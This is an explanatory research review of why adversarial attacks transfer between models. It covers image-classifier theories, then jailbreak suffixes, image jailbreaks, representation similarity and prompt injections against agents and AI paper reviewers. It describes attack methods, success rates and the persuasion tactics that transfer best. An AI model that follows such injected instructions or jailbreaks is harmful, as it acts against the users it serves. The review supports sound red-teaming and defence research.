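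Extra training on a particular model still helped considerably. After the researchers trained the attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Its success rate on the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, rose from 22.0% to 73.9%, even though it hadn't trained on that version. The attacker may have learned weaknesses that the two versions share, or it may have become better at attacking models in general. Testing it again on the other developers' models would help distinguish these explanations.

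## What explains transfer between image classifiers?

Chen and colleagues found nonsense words that worked on several language models and compared them to attacks on image classifiers, where researchers have studied transfer since 2013. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in a picture, calculates a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "bus", and outputs the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it.

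In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a particular wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried. Changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, label pictures of other things "ostrich".

Some of the altered images also fooled other classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The smallest changes that fooled one network raised the other's error rate from about 2% to only 6–8%. Larger changes in the same directions raised the error rate to 43% on one network and 27% on the other, while random noise of the same size produced error rates below 3%. Because the networks shared no training images, the transfer can't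 have come from quirks of particular images.

Researchers have since proposed many explanations, four of which have substantial evidence: classifiers respond almost linearly to small changes, their decision boundaries lie close together, they rely on the same patterns in the data, and their gradients point in similar directions.

### Near-linear responses

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes work because classifiers are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score of w·x. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. This change is written ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score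 by:

w · (ε·sign(w)) = ε × (sum of |w|)

The sum grows with the number of inputs, so tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average size of a weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.04.

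The same arithmetic shows how the change can transfer. Suppose a second model has weights of equal size, but their signs match the first model's on only 60% of inputs. The change pushes the second model's score the intended way on those inputs and the opposite way on the other 40%. The net shift is 20% of the first model's 15, or about 3, which is still nearly 80 times the effect of random noise. An attack can therefore transfer between models that are only slightly alike, provided the input has many dimensions. Whether a shift of 3 changes the second model's answer depends on how far ahead the correct label was.

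Deep networks aren't linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the classifier's error grows as the pixel's value increases. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction of the gradient's sign, made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. These changes were large, but people could still read the digits.

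Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that different models have similar weights because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to other models. When both models were wrong, a linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network, which is much less linear. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, two models would agree only 11% of the time. Linear behaviour seems to account for much of the agreement, though not all of it.

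*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation. Many networks compute a function made up of linear pieces, and the paper tests whether an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's underlying assumption. The result rules out exact linearity, but the output can still change at a fairly steady rate across many pieces, which is enough for near-linearity.

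*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, cites a study in which models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did not have similar weights. Similar weights may explain transfer on simpler data sets such as MNIST, but not on ImageNet.

### Nearby decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the border in the space of possible images where a classifier's answer changes from one label to another. If two classifiers have boundaries in nearly the same place, a change that pushes an image across one will probably push it across the other.

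Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many different directions an attacker can shift an image in to fool a classifier. For each MNIST digit, they looked for as many adversarial directions as possible that were perpendicular to one another, so that none was a mixture of the rest. They then tried each direction on a second network. They used both simple fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which are better suited to images.

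| Average per digit | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source | 44 | 15 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 25 | 2 |
| Random mixtures of directions that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of directions that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks therefore shared a 25-dimensional space of adversarial changes, out of 784 dimensions. The more dimensions each model's adversarial space has, the more likely two such spaces are to overlap. But the number of shared dimensions depends on the kind of network, since the convolutional networks shared only about two.

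The number of directions also shows that changes pointing only very roughly along the gradient were enough to fool the source. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the gradient, so for 44 directions that shared cosine is at most about 0.15.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that, in an adversarial direction, the average distance from a digit to one network's boundary was 1.64, while the boundaries of two networks were only 0.32 apart. Their attacks moved the image by 5, far enough to cross both. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that the smallest changes rarely transferred and larger ones often did. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions from one real digit to another, so the similarity isn't limited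 to adversarial directions.

However, attacks do not always transfer between vulnerable models, and Tramèr and colleagues built a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use the products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then set two pixels in the centre of every image so that their product was negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. The quadratic model could use this product to tell the digits apart perfectly, but the linear model could not.

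Both models were still easy to attack. An attacker could fool the quadratic model by altering the two central pixels and the linear model by altering the rest of the digit, but neither attack worked on the other model. Attacks can therefore fail to transfer between two accurate, vulnerable models if the models rely on different features. The data set was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether this happens with any real data set.

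### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Why would separately trained models end up with similar boundaries? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

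average of y·f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still tends to match the label after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label images correctly, but a slight change to the image can remove it. A dog's ears are a robust feature because a slight change in brightness doesn't remove them. A faint texture that is more common in dog photographs could be useful but not robust. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use the texture as readily as the ears. If two classifiers learn to use the same texture, an attacker can fool both by altering it.

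To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues began with an ordinary classifier and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that the classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then replaced the image's correct label with that wrong one. A photograph in the new training set might be labelled "cat", for example, though a person would still see a dog. The researchers then trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

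The new classifier did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that the alterations were not meaningless noise, which should have taught it nothing useful about cats. The table also includes a version of the experiment on a restricted set of ImageNet classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
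| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row reports the more demanding test. When wrong labels are random, some visible information about the new label may leak into the altered images, though Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect is small. When every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The classifier's 43.7% accuracy means it must have learned much of what it knew from the alterations.

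Ilyas and colleagues then connected this to transfer. They trained five network designs on altered images made with ResNet-50, a common photo classifier. The designs that learned more from these images, as measured on ordinary photographs, were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. Five designs are a small sample, but a result from Preetum Nakkiran is consistent with the finding. Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that did not transfer, and a classifier trained on images with these changes learned little. The changes also show that non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

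*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later reported that these features are useful mainly to models that learn in the same way. Some models learn from labels, while others learn by comparing images or filling in missing parts. Attacks made on one kind of model transferred poorly to the others. A model's training task may therefore matter as much as the data.

People can sometimes see the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that when researchers average the changes several networks produce for the same image, much of the noise cancels out and recognisable shapes appear, such as parts of a frog. At least some attacks seem to add a faint version of something a person would also associate with the wrong label.

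### Aligned gradients and smooth source models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a formula for how much damage a transferred attack does. They measure damage by the target's loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse. If the attacker moves an image a distance ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss increases by approximately:

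ε × (size of the target's gradient) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. In the earlier example, where two linear models agreed in sign on 60% of inputs, the cosine is 0.2, so the second model's score shifted by a fifth as much. The formula assumes that the loss is roughly linear over the distance ε, so it depends partly on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

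The formula leaves out how the attacker finds the change. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that would move if someone retrained the model on a fresh sample of data. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may work only on that model. Demontis and colleagues therefore expected smoother, simpler models to be better sources of transferable attacks.

The experiments tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using simple and complex versions of several kinds of classifier. Attacks transferred better when the cosine was higher. Attacks built on simple models generally transferred better than those built on complex models, and complex models were easier to attack. On the digits, attacks built on models trained with a fifth of the data transferred about as well as those built on models trained with all of it.

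These comparisons are valid only between versions of the same kind of classifier, and the neural networks had at most two hidden layers. An outsider also can't use the results to predict which attacks will transfer, because calculating the cosine requires access to the target's internals.

### Why transfer can be lopsided

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) discusses two objections to the idea that attacks transfer because models have similar decision boundaries. Transfer rates often change when the source and target models swap roles, but similarity is the same in both directions. Attacks also succeed less often if the target has to give the same wrong label as the source, even though models with similar boundaries should make the same mistakes.

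Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues compared two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalized large weights. Examples made on the classifier with the stronger penalty caused an error rate of 87.1% on the other, compared with 11.7% in the opposite direction. The second figure is barely above the 10% error rate that the classifier being attacked had on unaltered digits. But the comparison isn't fair, because the attacks that transferred well also changed the images about 60% more.

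Attacks can transfer from one model to another but not back, even when the models have similar boundaries. Suppose that moving an input in some direction changes model A's answer after a distance of 2.0 and model B's after 1.6. The gap between the boundaries is 0.4 whichever model is the source. But an attack that moves the input just far enough to fool A also fools B, while one that moves it just far enough to fool B doesn't fool A.

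Demontis and colleagues' formula predicts that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other, even when they are all the same size. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the damage also depends on the size of the target's gradient. If A's gradient is five times as large as B's, an attack made on B does five times as much damage to A as an attack made on A does to B.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, a defence called adversarial training. Attacks made on the robust network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while attacks made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 19.6% of the time. Direct attacks of the same kind fooled the ordinary network 89.4% of the time and the robust one 17.9%. Attacks from the ordinary network therefore worked on the robust one about as well as direct attacks did, so the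 transfer rate was lower mostly because the robust network is harder to fool.

Transfer also depends on the starting image. Katzir and Elovici trained one source network and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting weights, then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images. The share of targets that an example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. Some images were apparently easy to attack on nearly every network, much as some test cases for agents are easy for every attacker.

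In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues examined which wrong labels the target models gave. The target most often made the same mistake as the source, but in a sizeable minority of cases it made a different one. An attack that makes the source label a cat "dog" might make the target label it "frog". Waseda and colleagues suggest this happens because both models use the non-robust features that the attack changed, but use them differently.

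If so, attacks that must produce one particular wrong label should be harder to transfer than attacks that can produce any wrong label. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* cites a large study in which attacks aimed at a chosen label did not transfer between network designs.

### Are robust classifiers better sources?

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that adversarial examples made on slightly robust classifiers fooled ordinary classifiers of other designs more often than examples made on ordinary classifiers did. The paper's explanation is that more models share robust features than non-robust ones. But transfer declined as the source classifier's robustness increased beyond that slight level.

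Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, got the opposite result with a highly robust source. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust sources lowered the attack success rate by an average of 35 percentage points compared with ordinary sources. The success rate of one attack method, GHOST, fell from 49% to 18%. Against robust targets, robust sources raised the average success rate by about 6 points, and GHOST's rate rose from 0.5% to 8% on one of the most robust models.

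These findings are compatible, because Djilani and colleagues studied much more robust sources than earlier work had. A very robust classifier relies mainly on features that small changes to an image hardly affect. An attack made on it probably directs most of its small change at those features and has little effect on the fragile ones that an ordinary classifier uses. A slightly robust source may still use enough fragile features for attacks made on it to affect both kinds. The best source therefore depends on the target, and matching the two seems to matter more than making the source as robust as possible.

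In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, by contrast, attacks on the most robust model worked well on all the others. But injection writers don't have to keep their changes too small to notice, so the drawback of using a very robust source model may not apply to them.

### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations could be true. Shared non-robust features could cause two models' gradients to align, and aligned gradients would bring their boundaries close together in the directions attackers use. But Zhang and colleagues describe the cause of adversarial examples as an open question. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer and argue that researchers tested most of them under overly easy conditions, with large changes to the images or undefended targets.

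Each explanation nevertheless makes a prediction that researchers can test separately, including on other kinds of model.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linear responses | An attack's effect grows steadily with the size of the change, and the same change works on many inputs | Attacks that work only at one exact size or on one input |
| Nearby boundaries | Attacks that go well past the source's boundary transfer more often, and mixtures of transferable attacks also transfer | Attacks that barely fool the source transferring just as well as stronger ones |
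| Non-robust features | A model trained only on attacked inputs, with the attacker's labels, does well on ordinary inputs, and models that learn more this way are easier to fool by transfer | Attacks that transfer widely but teach a new model nothing |
| Aligned gradients | The angle between two models' gradients and the size of the target's gradient predict transfer before anyone tries an attack, and smoother sources do better | Frequent transfer between models whose gradients are unrelated |

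## Do the explanations from image classifiers hold for language models?

The explanations from image classifiers hold only partly for language models. Language models with similar internals seem to share some weaknesses, as we would expect if the explanations held. But most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, and hardly anyone has tested the explanations on injections against agents. Text also differs from images in ways that allow a simpler explanation. Models may follow the same injections because they all understand the same language.

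### How attacks on text differ from attacks on images

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation relies on adding up tiny changes, such as brightening a pixel by 1%, across the 150,000 or so values in a photograph. A short injection may have only a hundred tokens, and the attacker can't change a token slightly, only replace it or leave it alone. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, point out that this gives attackers fewer dimensions to work with and makes attacks harder to find.

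An injection doesn't have to be small, either. An image attack has to leave the picture looking much the same, or it wouldn't be clear that the classifier had made a mistake. Nobody compares an injected email with an original, and often no person reads it before the agent does.

The most important difference between a prompt injection and an adversarial image is that the injection has a meaning. A classifier that labels a slightly altered photo of a dog "ostrich" has misread the picture, while an agent that forwards a file because of an instruction in an email has understood the email but wrongly acted on it. Two models from different companies should both understand a plain English instruction, so an injection can transfer between them even if they share no flaw in how they process text.

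Text that looks like nonsense to people may also carry some meaning for a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that strings found by a search lay close, in a model's representations, to the kind of text the search was designed to produce. It suggests that the model processes such a string much like a meaningful sentence. Zou and colleagues also noticed that some parts of their strings, but not others, read like garbled versions of a sensible instruction.

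### The dispute over nonsense suffixes

Much of the early debate about transfer between language models concerned suffixes, strings of tokens that a search program finds and an attacker adds to a harmful request. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the GCG search and ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, with 25 harmful requests. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests. The table gives success rates in percent for these models, which are now long out of date.

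| Target | Request alone | Best single suffix made on Vicuna | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The last column is higher partly because the attacker gets more tries. Image attacks are known to transfer well between a model and an imitation of it, and Zou and colleagues guessed that the Vicuna suffixes did so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They proposed testing this by building similar imitations of Claude and other models.

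Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, disputed how general the result was. They tested suffixes on 13 open models and found almost no transfer to the six whose developers had used preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people rate highly. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The final version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), found the same with two other attack methods, one of which produces fluent text. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the 2023 results, so they attribute the disagreement to having tested a wider range of models.

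Those six models were hard to attack even directly. Suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. When a model resists even the suffixes made for it, low transfer is weak evidence about whether it shares weaknesses with other models.

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* later reported success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 76% on GPT-4o, using a search that also targeted the source model's refusal mechanism. It found that suffixes could transfer even when the search used only one model and one request. The dispute therefore seems to have been about particular searches and targets, and neither side showed whether suffixes transfer in general.

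Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or older open models and calculated each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its representations of harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes that pushed a request's representation further from refusal were more likely to work on other requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred from one to the other.

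The push also predicted which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5. Too few transferred the other way for a meaningful analysis.

If suffixes transfer by suppressing refusal, we can learn little from them about injections that never trigger a refusal.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on more than 40 open vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, and worked with many different requests, but had almost no effect on other models. This was true even when two models shared a vision component or a language model, and when the researchers optimised one image on eight models at once. Researchers had expected image jailbreaks to transfer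 because attacks on image classifiers and some text jailbreaks do.

The attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. On the source model, one image raised a harmfulness score to about 87.5%. On three models that had started from the same weights and trained on the same data plus some extra, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In another test, an image that worked on a model after one pass through its training data lost most of its effect once the model had completed three passes. Attacking eight near-copies together produced strong transfer to most of the remaining ones.

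*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations. Models trained on similar data tend to give similar outputs for the same input, but they can encode that input very differently. A change to the input may therefore affect two models alike, while a change designed for one model's internal numbers may have no meaningful effect on the other.

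They prove this for two simple networks that always give the same output but use different representations:

1. The first network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and calculates its output as a weighted sum, w·φ(x).
2. The second network rotates that list and rotates its weights to match. The rotations cancel, so its output is the same for every input.
3. If an attacker changes the input, both networks receive the same new input and give the same new output. The attack transfers perfectly.
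4. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the list of numbers, the first network's output shifts by w·δ. The second network's output shifts by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation.
5. The most damaging δ for the first network points in the same direction as w. The second network's shift, as a fraction of the first's, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

For a random rotation, the cosine is negative half the time, which means the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is about:

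√(2 / (πH))

When the representation has H = 4,096 numbers, a common size for mid-sized open models, the second network shifts on average only 1.2% as much as the first. This average falls slowly, halving when H quadruples, but the chance of strong transfer falls much faster. At H = 4,096, the chance of a shift at least 10% as large as the first network's is below three in a billion.

Step 3 is true by construction, because two networks that compute the same function share every weakness in that function. The proof therefore explains why representation attacks fail to transfer, but not why separately trained models would be vulnerable to the same inputs. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

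Their experiments mostly fit the distinction.

| Models | Attack on the input | Attack on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image classifiers differing only in their random seed | Worked about as well on other classifiers, or slightly less well | Much weaker on other classifiers, except sometimes when made in the first layer |
| Language models from different developers | Some transfer, in Zou and colleagues' suffix experiments | Almost no transfer |
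| Vision-language models | Text suffixes succeeded 0% to 100% of the time on new models | Images had almost no effect on new models |

For language models, the representation attack was a "soft prompt", a set of 80 lists of numbers that the researchers fed into the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in some of their later training. These versions had nearly identical representations, with average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

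Image attacks count as representation attacks here because these vision-language models use an adapter to convert the picture into lists of numbers, which it passes to the language model alongside the text, and each model's adapter learns its own encoding. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the adapter's output directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer. They did not test models that process images without an adapter.

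An injection in an email or on a web page changes the input, so by this account it can transfer, but the account doesn't predict how often it will. The texts that Hofer and colleagues generated using gradients from Qwen3-4B also changed the input, and they mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family.

### Do models with similar representations share weaknesses?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (titled *Jailbreak transferability emerges from shared representations* in another version). They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The prompts applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model responded to each prompt ten times, and a judge scored the responses. The average score measured the prompt's strength on that model.

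To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar representations in a given model, called its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they share, divided by the number that appear in either model. For example, if two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change this measure, so the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof would have a similarity of 1.

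Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted whether it would work on the target, for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models. Their measure is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target. Unlike a transfer rate, this measure doesn't rise just because the target is easy to attack.

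Models with very similar representations always shared jailbreaks, and the relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But some models with dissimilar representations also shared jailbreaks, so similarity can't be the only cause. Another may be that some of the 33 strategies work well on almost any model.

#### Making two models more similar

Correlations can't show whether similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also changed how similar the models were. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The training data combined the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions with the student's own earlier refusals of harmful requests, so that the student would keep refusing them. It included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

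When Qwen 2.5 14B (the student) was trained to imitate Gemma 2 27B (the teacher), their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in two other pairs of models from different families. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, including new ones that the researchers made on the student after distillation. This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, and the result supports their guess about Vicuna.

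However, similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. Another possible explanation is that the set of jailbreaks counted as strong changed. If distillation made the student harder to attack, fewer prompts would pass the threshold, and those that did would tend to work better on any target. Distilling from a third model would help separate these explanations. If similarity is the cause, transfer from that student to the original teacher should improve less.

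*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern with GCG suffixes. Within a family of models, similarity and transfer had a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly lower transfer. Three other similarity measures also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones between them. These figures use raw success rates, so differences in how easy each target is to attack could distort either correlation. Still, an attacker working on an open model usually wants to reach a closed model from another family, and similarity did not predict higher transfer between families.

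Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared representations drive transfer, and built a defence on that basis. The defence trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from how another model does, to refuse those requests, and to keep its ordinary answers unchanged. Transferred suffixes then succeeded about 1% of the time on Mistral 7B, down from 36%.

But transferred attacks fell to zero even when the researchers left out the part of the training that pushes the representations apart. That part does seem useful, because the model refused many more harmless requests without it. Still, refusal training alone could have stopped the attacks, so the drop isn't good evidence that similar representations caused them to transfer.

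The defence also did little against one attack that rewords requests in ordinary language, reducing the attack's success rate on Llama 3 only from 50% to 42%. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that attacks based on meaning needn't depend on the representations the defence targeted. This isn't true of all such attacks, though, since another rewording attack's success rate fell by 50 points on the same model. The first result is still a reason for caution in applying results about suffixes to readable injections.

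### Do models make the same mistakes because they share training data?

Models could also share weaknesses because their developers train them on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides indirect evidence from multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

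On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 or 8 percentage points, and so did sharing an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies have not announced any link between the models. Models with different brand names may therefore be less independent than they look.

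The comparison with random choice probably overstates how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people too, and two unrelated models would both tend to choose them. The study also didn't examine training data, so it can't show that shared data caused the agreement. And getting a science question wrong is a different kind of mistake from obeying a stranger's email, as an agent might.

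Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment is a better test of the shared-data explanation, and its results are evidence against it. Small models trained on identical data in separate runs had much less similar weak points than models that shared a run. At least at that size, the same data was not enough to produce the same weaknesses.

### Testing the image explanations on agents

#### Near-linear responses

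If models respond almost linearly, the same change should work on many inputs, as it does for image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single small changes that made a classifier mislabel most images and also worked well on other classifiers. Some injections also work across many tasks, such as the template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios in the 2026 competition. But this isn't evidence of linearity, because an instruction can work in many tasks by making sense in all of them.

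The linear explanation also predicts that an attack's effect grows steadily with its size. Ball and colleagues' results are consistent with this for jailbreaks, since suffixes that pushed the model further from refusal worked more often. Nobody has a good measure of size for injections. In the AgentBeats competition, some winning attacks failed when a single word was different. That seems inconsistent with a steady effect, although a small internal change could still be enough to switch a model from ignoring an instruction to following it. Agent experiments have not really tested this explanation.

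#### Nearby boundaries

If two models have similar decision boundaries, attacks that go well past the source model's boundary should transfer more often than attacks that barely cross it. Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better supports this. For agents, the closest evidence comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, where attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. An attack strong enough to beat a robust model may be well past a weaker model's boundary.

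This pattern fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because any theory in which attacks differ in strength predicts it. A better test would be to run each injection many times on a single source model and see whether, within the same scenarios, those that succeed most often also transfer best.

If the explanation is right, mixtures of transferable attacks should also transfer. There is no obvious way to average two pieces of text, but Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one. The success rate rose from 47% to 80% on GPT-3.5, but fell from 29% to 24% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 14% on PaLM 2. They report that GPT-4 often responded to the long suffix by asking for clarification. Joining texts is therefore a poor substitute for mixing directions in an image.

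#### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between image classifiers because the classifiers share useful patterns that people can't see. Readable injections don't need such patterns because they exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. That tendency is also useful, but people can see it, and a small change to the text doesn't easily remove it.

Nonsense strings are a fairer test of the explanation, and the results mostly don't support it. The texts that Hofer and colleagues generated using gradients almost always failed on GPT-5, and it isn't clear how much AutoInject's nonsense endings helped beyond the readable text before them. If models share many hidden patterns, they don't seem to share them widely enough for these attacks to transfer reliably.

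Distillation is better evidence for the explanation, because copying harmless answers gave the student some of the teacher's weaknesses. This suggests that ordinary training data can pass weaknesses from one model to another, though so far the evidence covers only jailbreaks. Researchers could apply Ilyas and colleagues' main test to agents by training a model only on nonsense strings, each paired with the action it had caused in another model. If the new model became better at following ordinary instructions, the strings must contain patterns that are useful to models even though people can't read them.

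#### Aligned gradients

If the explanation from image classifiers holds, attacks should transfer better when two models' gradients point the same way and when the target's gradient is large. Most published agent results come from closed models, whose gradients outsiders can't measure. Similarity of representations is a rough substitute, but it predicted transfer well within model families and badly between them. The target's overall vulnerability clearly matters for agents. Larger gradients could explain this, but models can be vulnerable for many other reasons.

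Demontis and colleagues also expected attacks to transfer badly if they fit the source model too closely. Zou and colleagues saw this with suffixes, which kept improving on the source models as the search continued but became less effective on other models after about the halfway point. Some injections made by gradient search may fail to transfer for the same reason. This can't fully explain transfer between agents, though, because in two of Hofer and colleagues' environments a search that chose replacements at random did better than one that used gradients. Most human attackers don't use gradients either, and their attacks still transfer.

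#### Shared understanding

Language models may follow the same injections because they understand them in the same way, an explanation with no close equivalent in image research. If so, readable attacks should transfer better than nonsense, and the kind of argument in an injection should matter more than its exact wording.

The evidence from agents broadly fits this. The injections in TRAP were readable and transferred well above chance. Korgul and colleagues found that appeals to what other people had done and appeals to consistency worked most reliably across the models. Models may have learned from human writing to respond to such appeals, but the benchmark didn't test this.

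*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) gives another example, with injections hidden in research papers to influence AI reviewers. Injections developed with GPT-5 tended to be long and to claim authority. They raised the average score by 2.2 points when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was the reviewer, and by 2.7 when DeepSeek-Chat was. Injections developed with DeepSeek-Chat were mostly short, direct orders, and raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points. GPT-5 could presumably understand a short order, so understanding an injection isn't enough to make a model follow it. The reviewers only had to give a score, which is much simpler than an agent's work.

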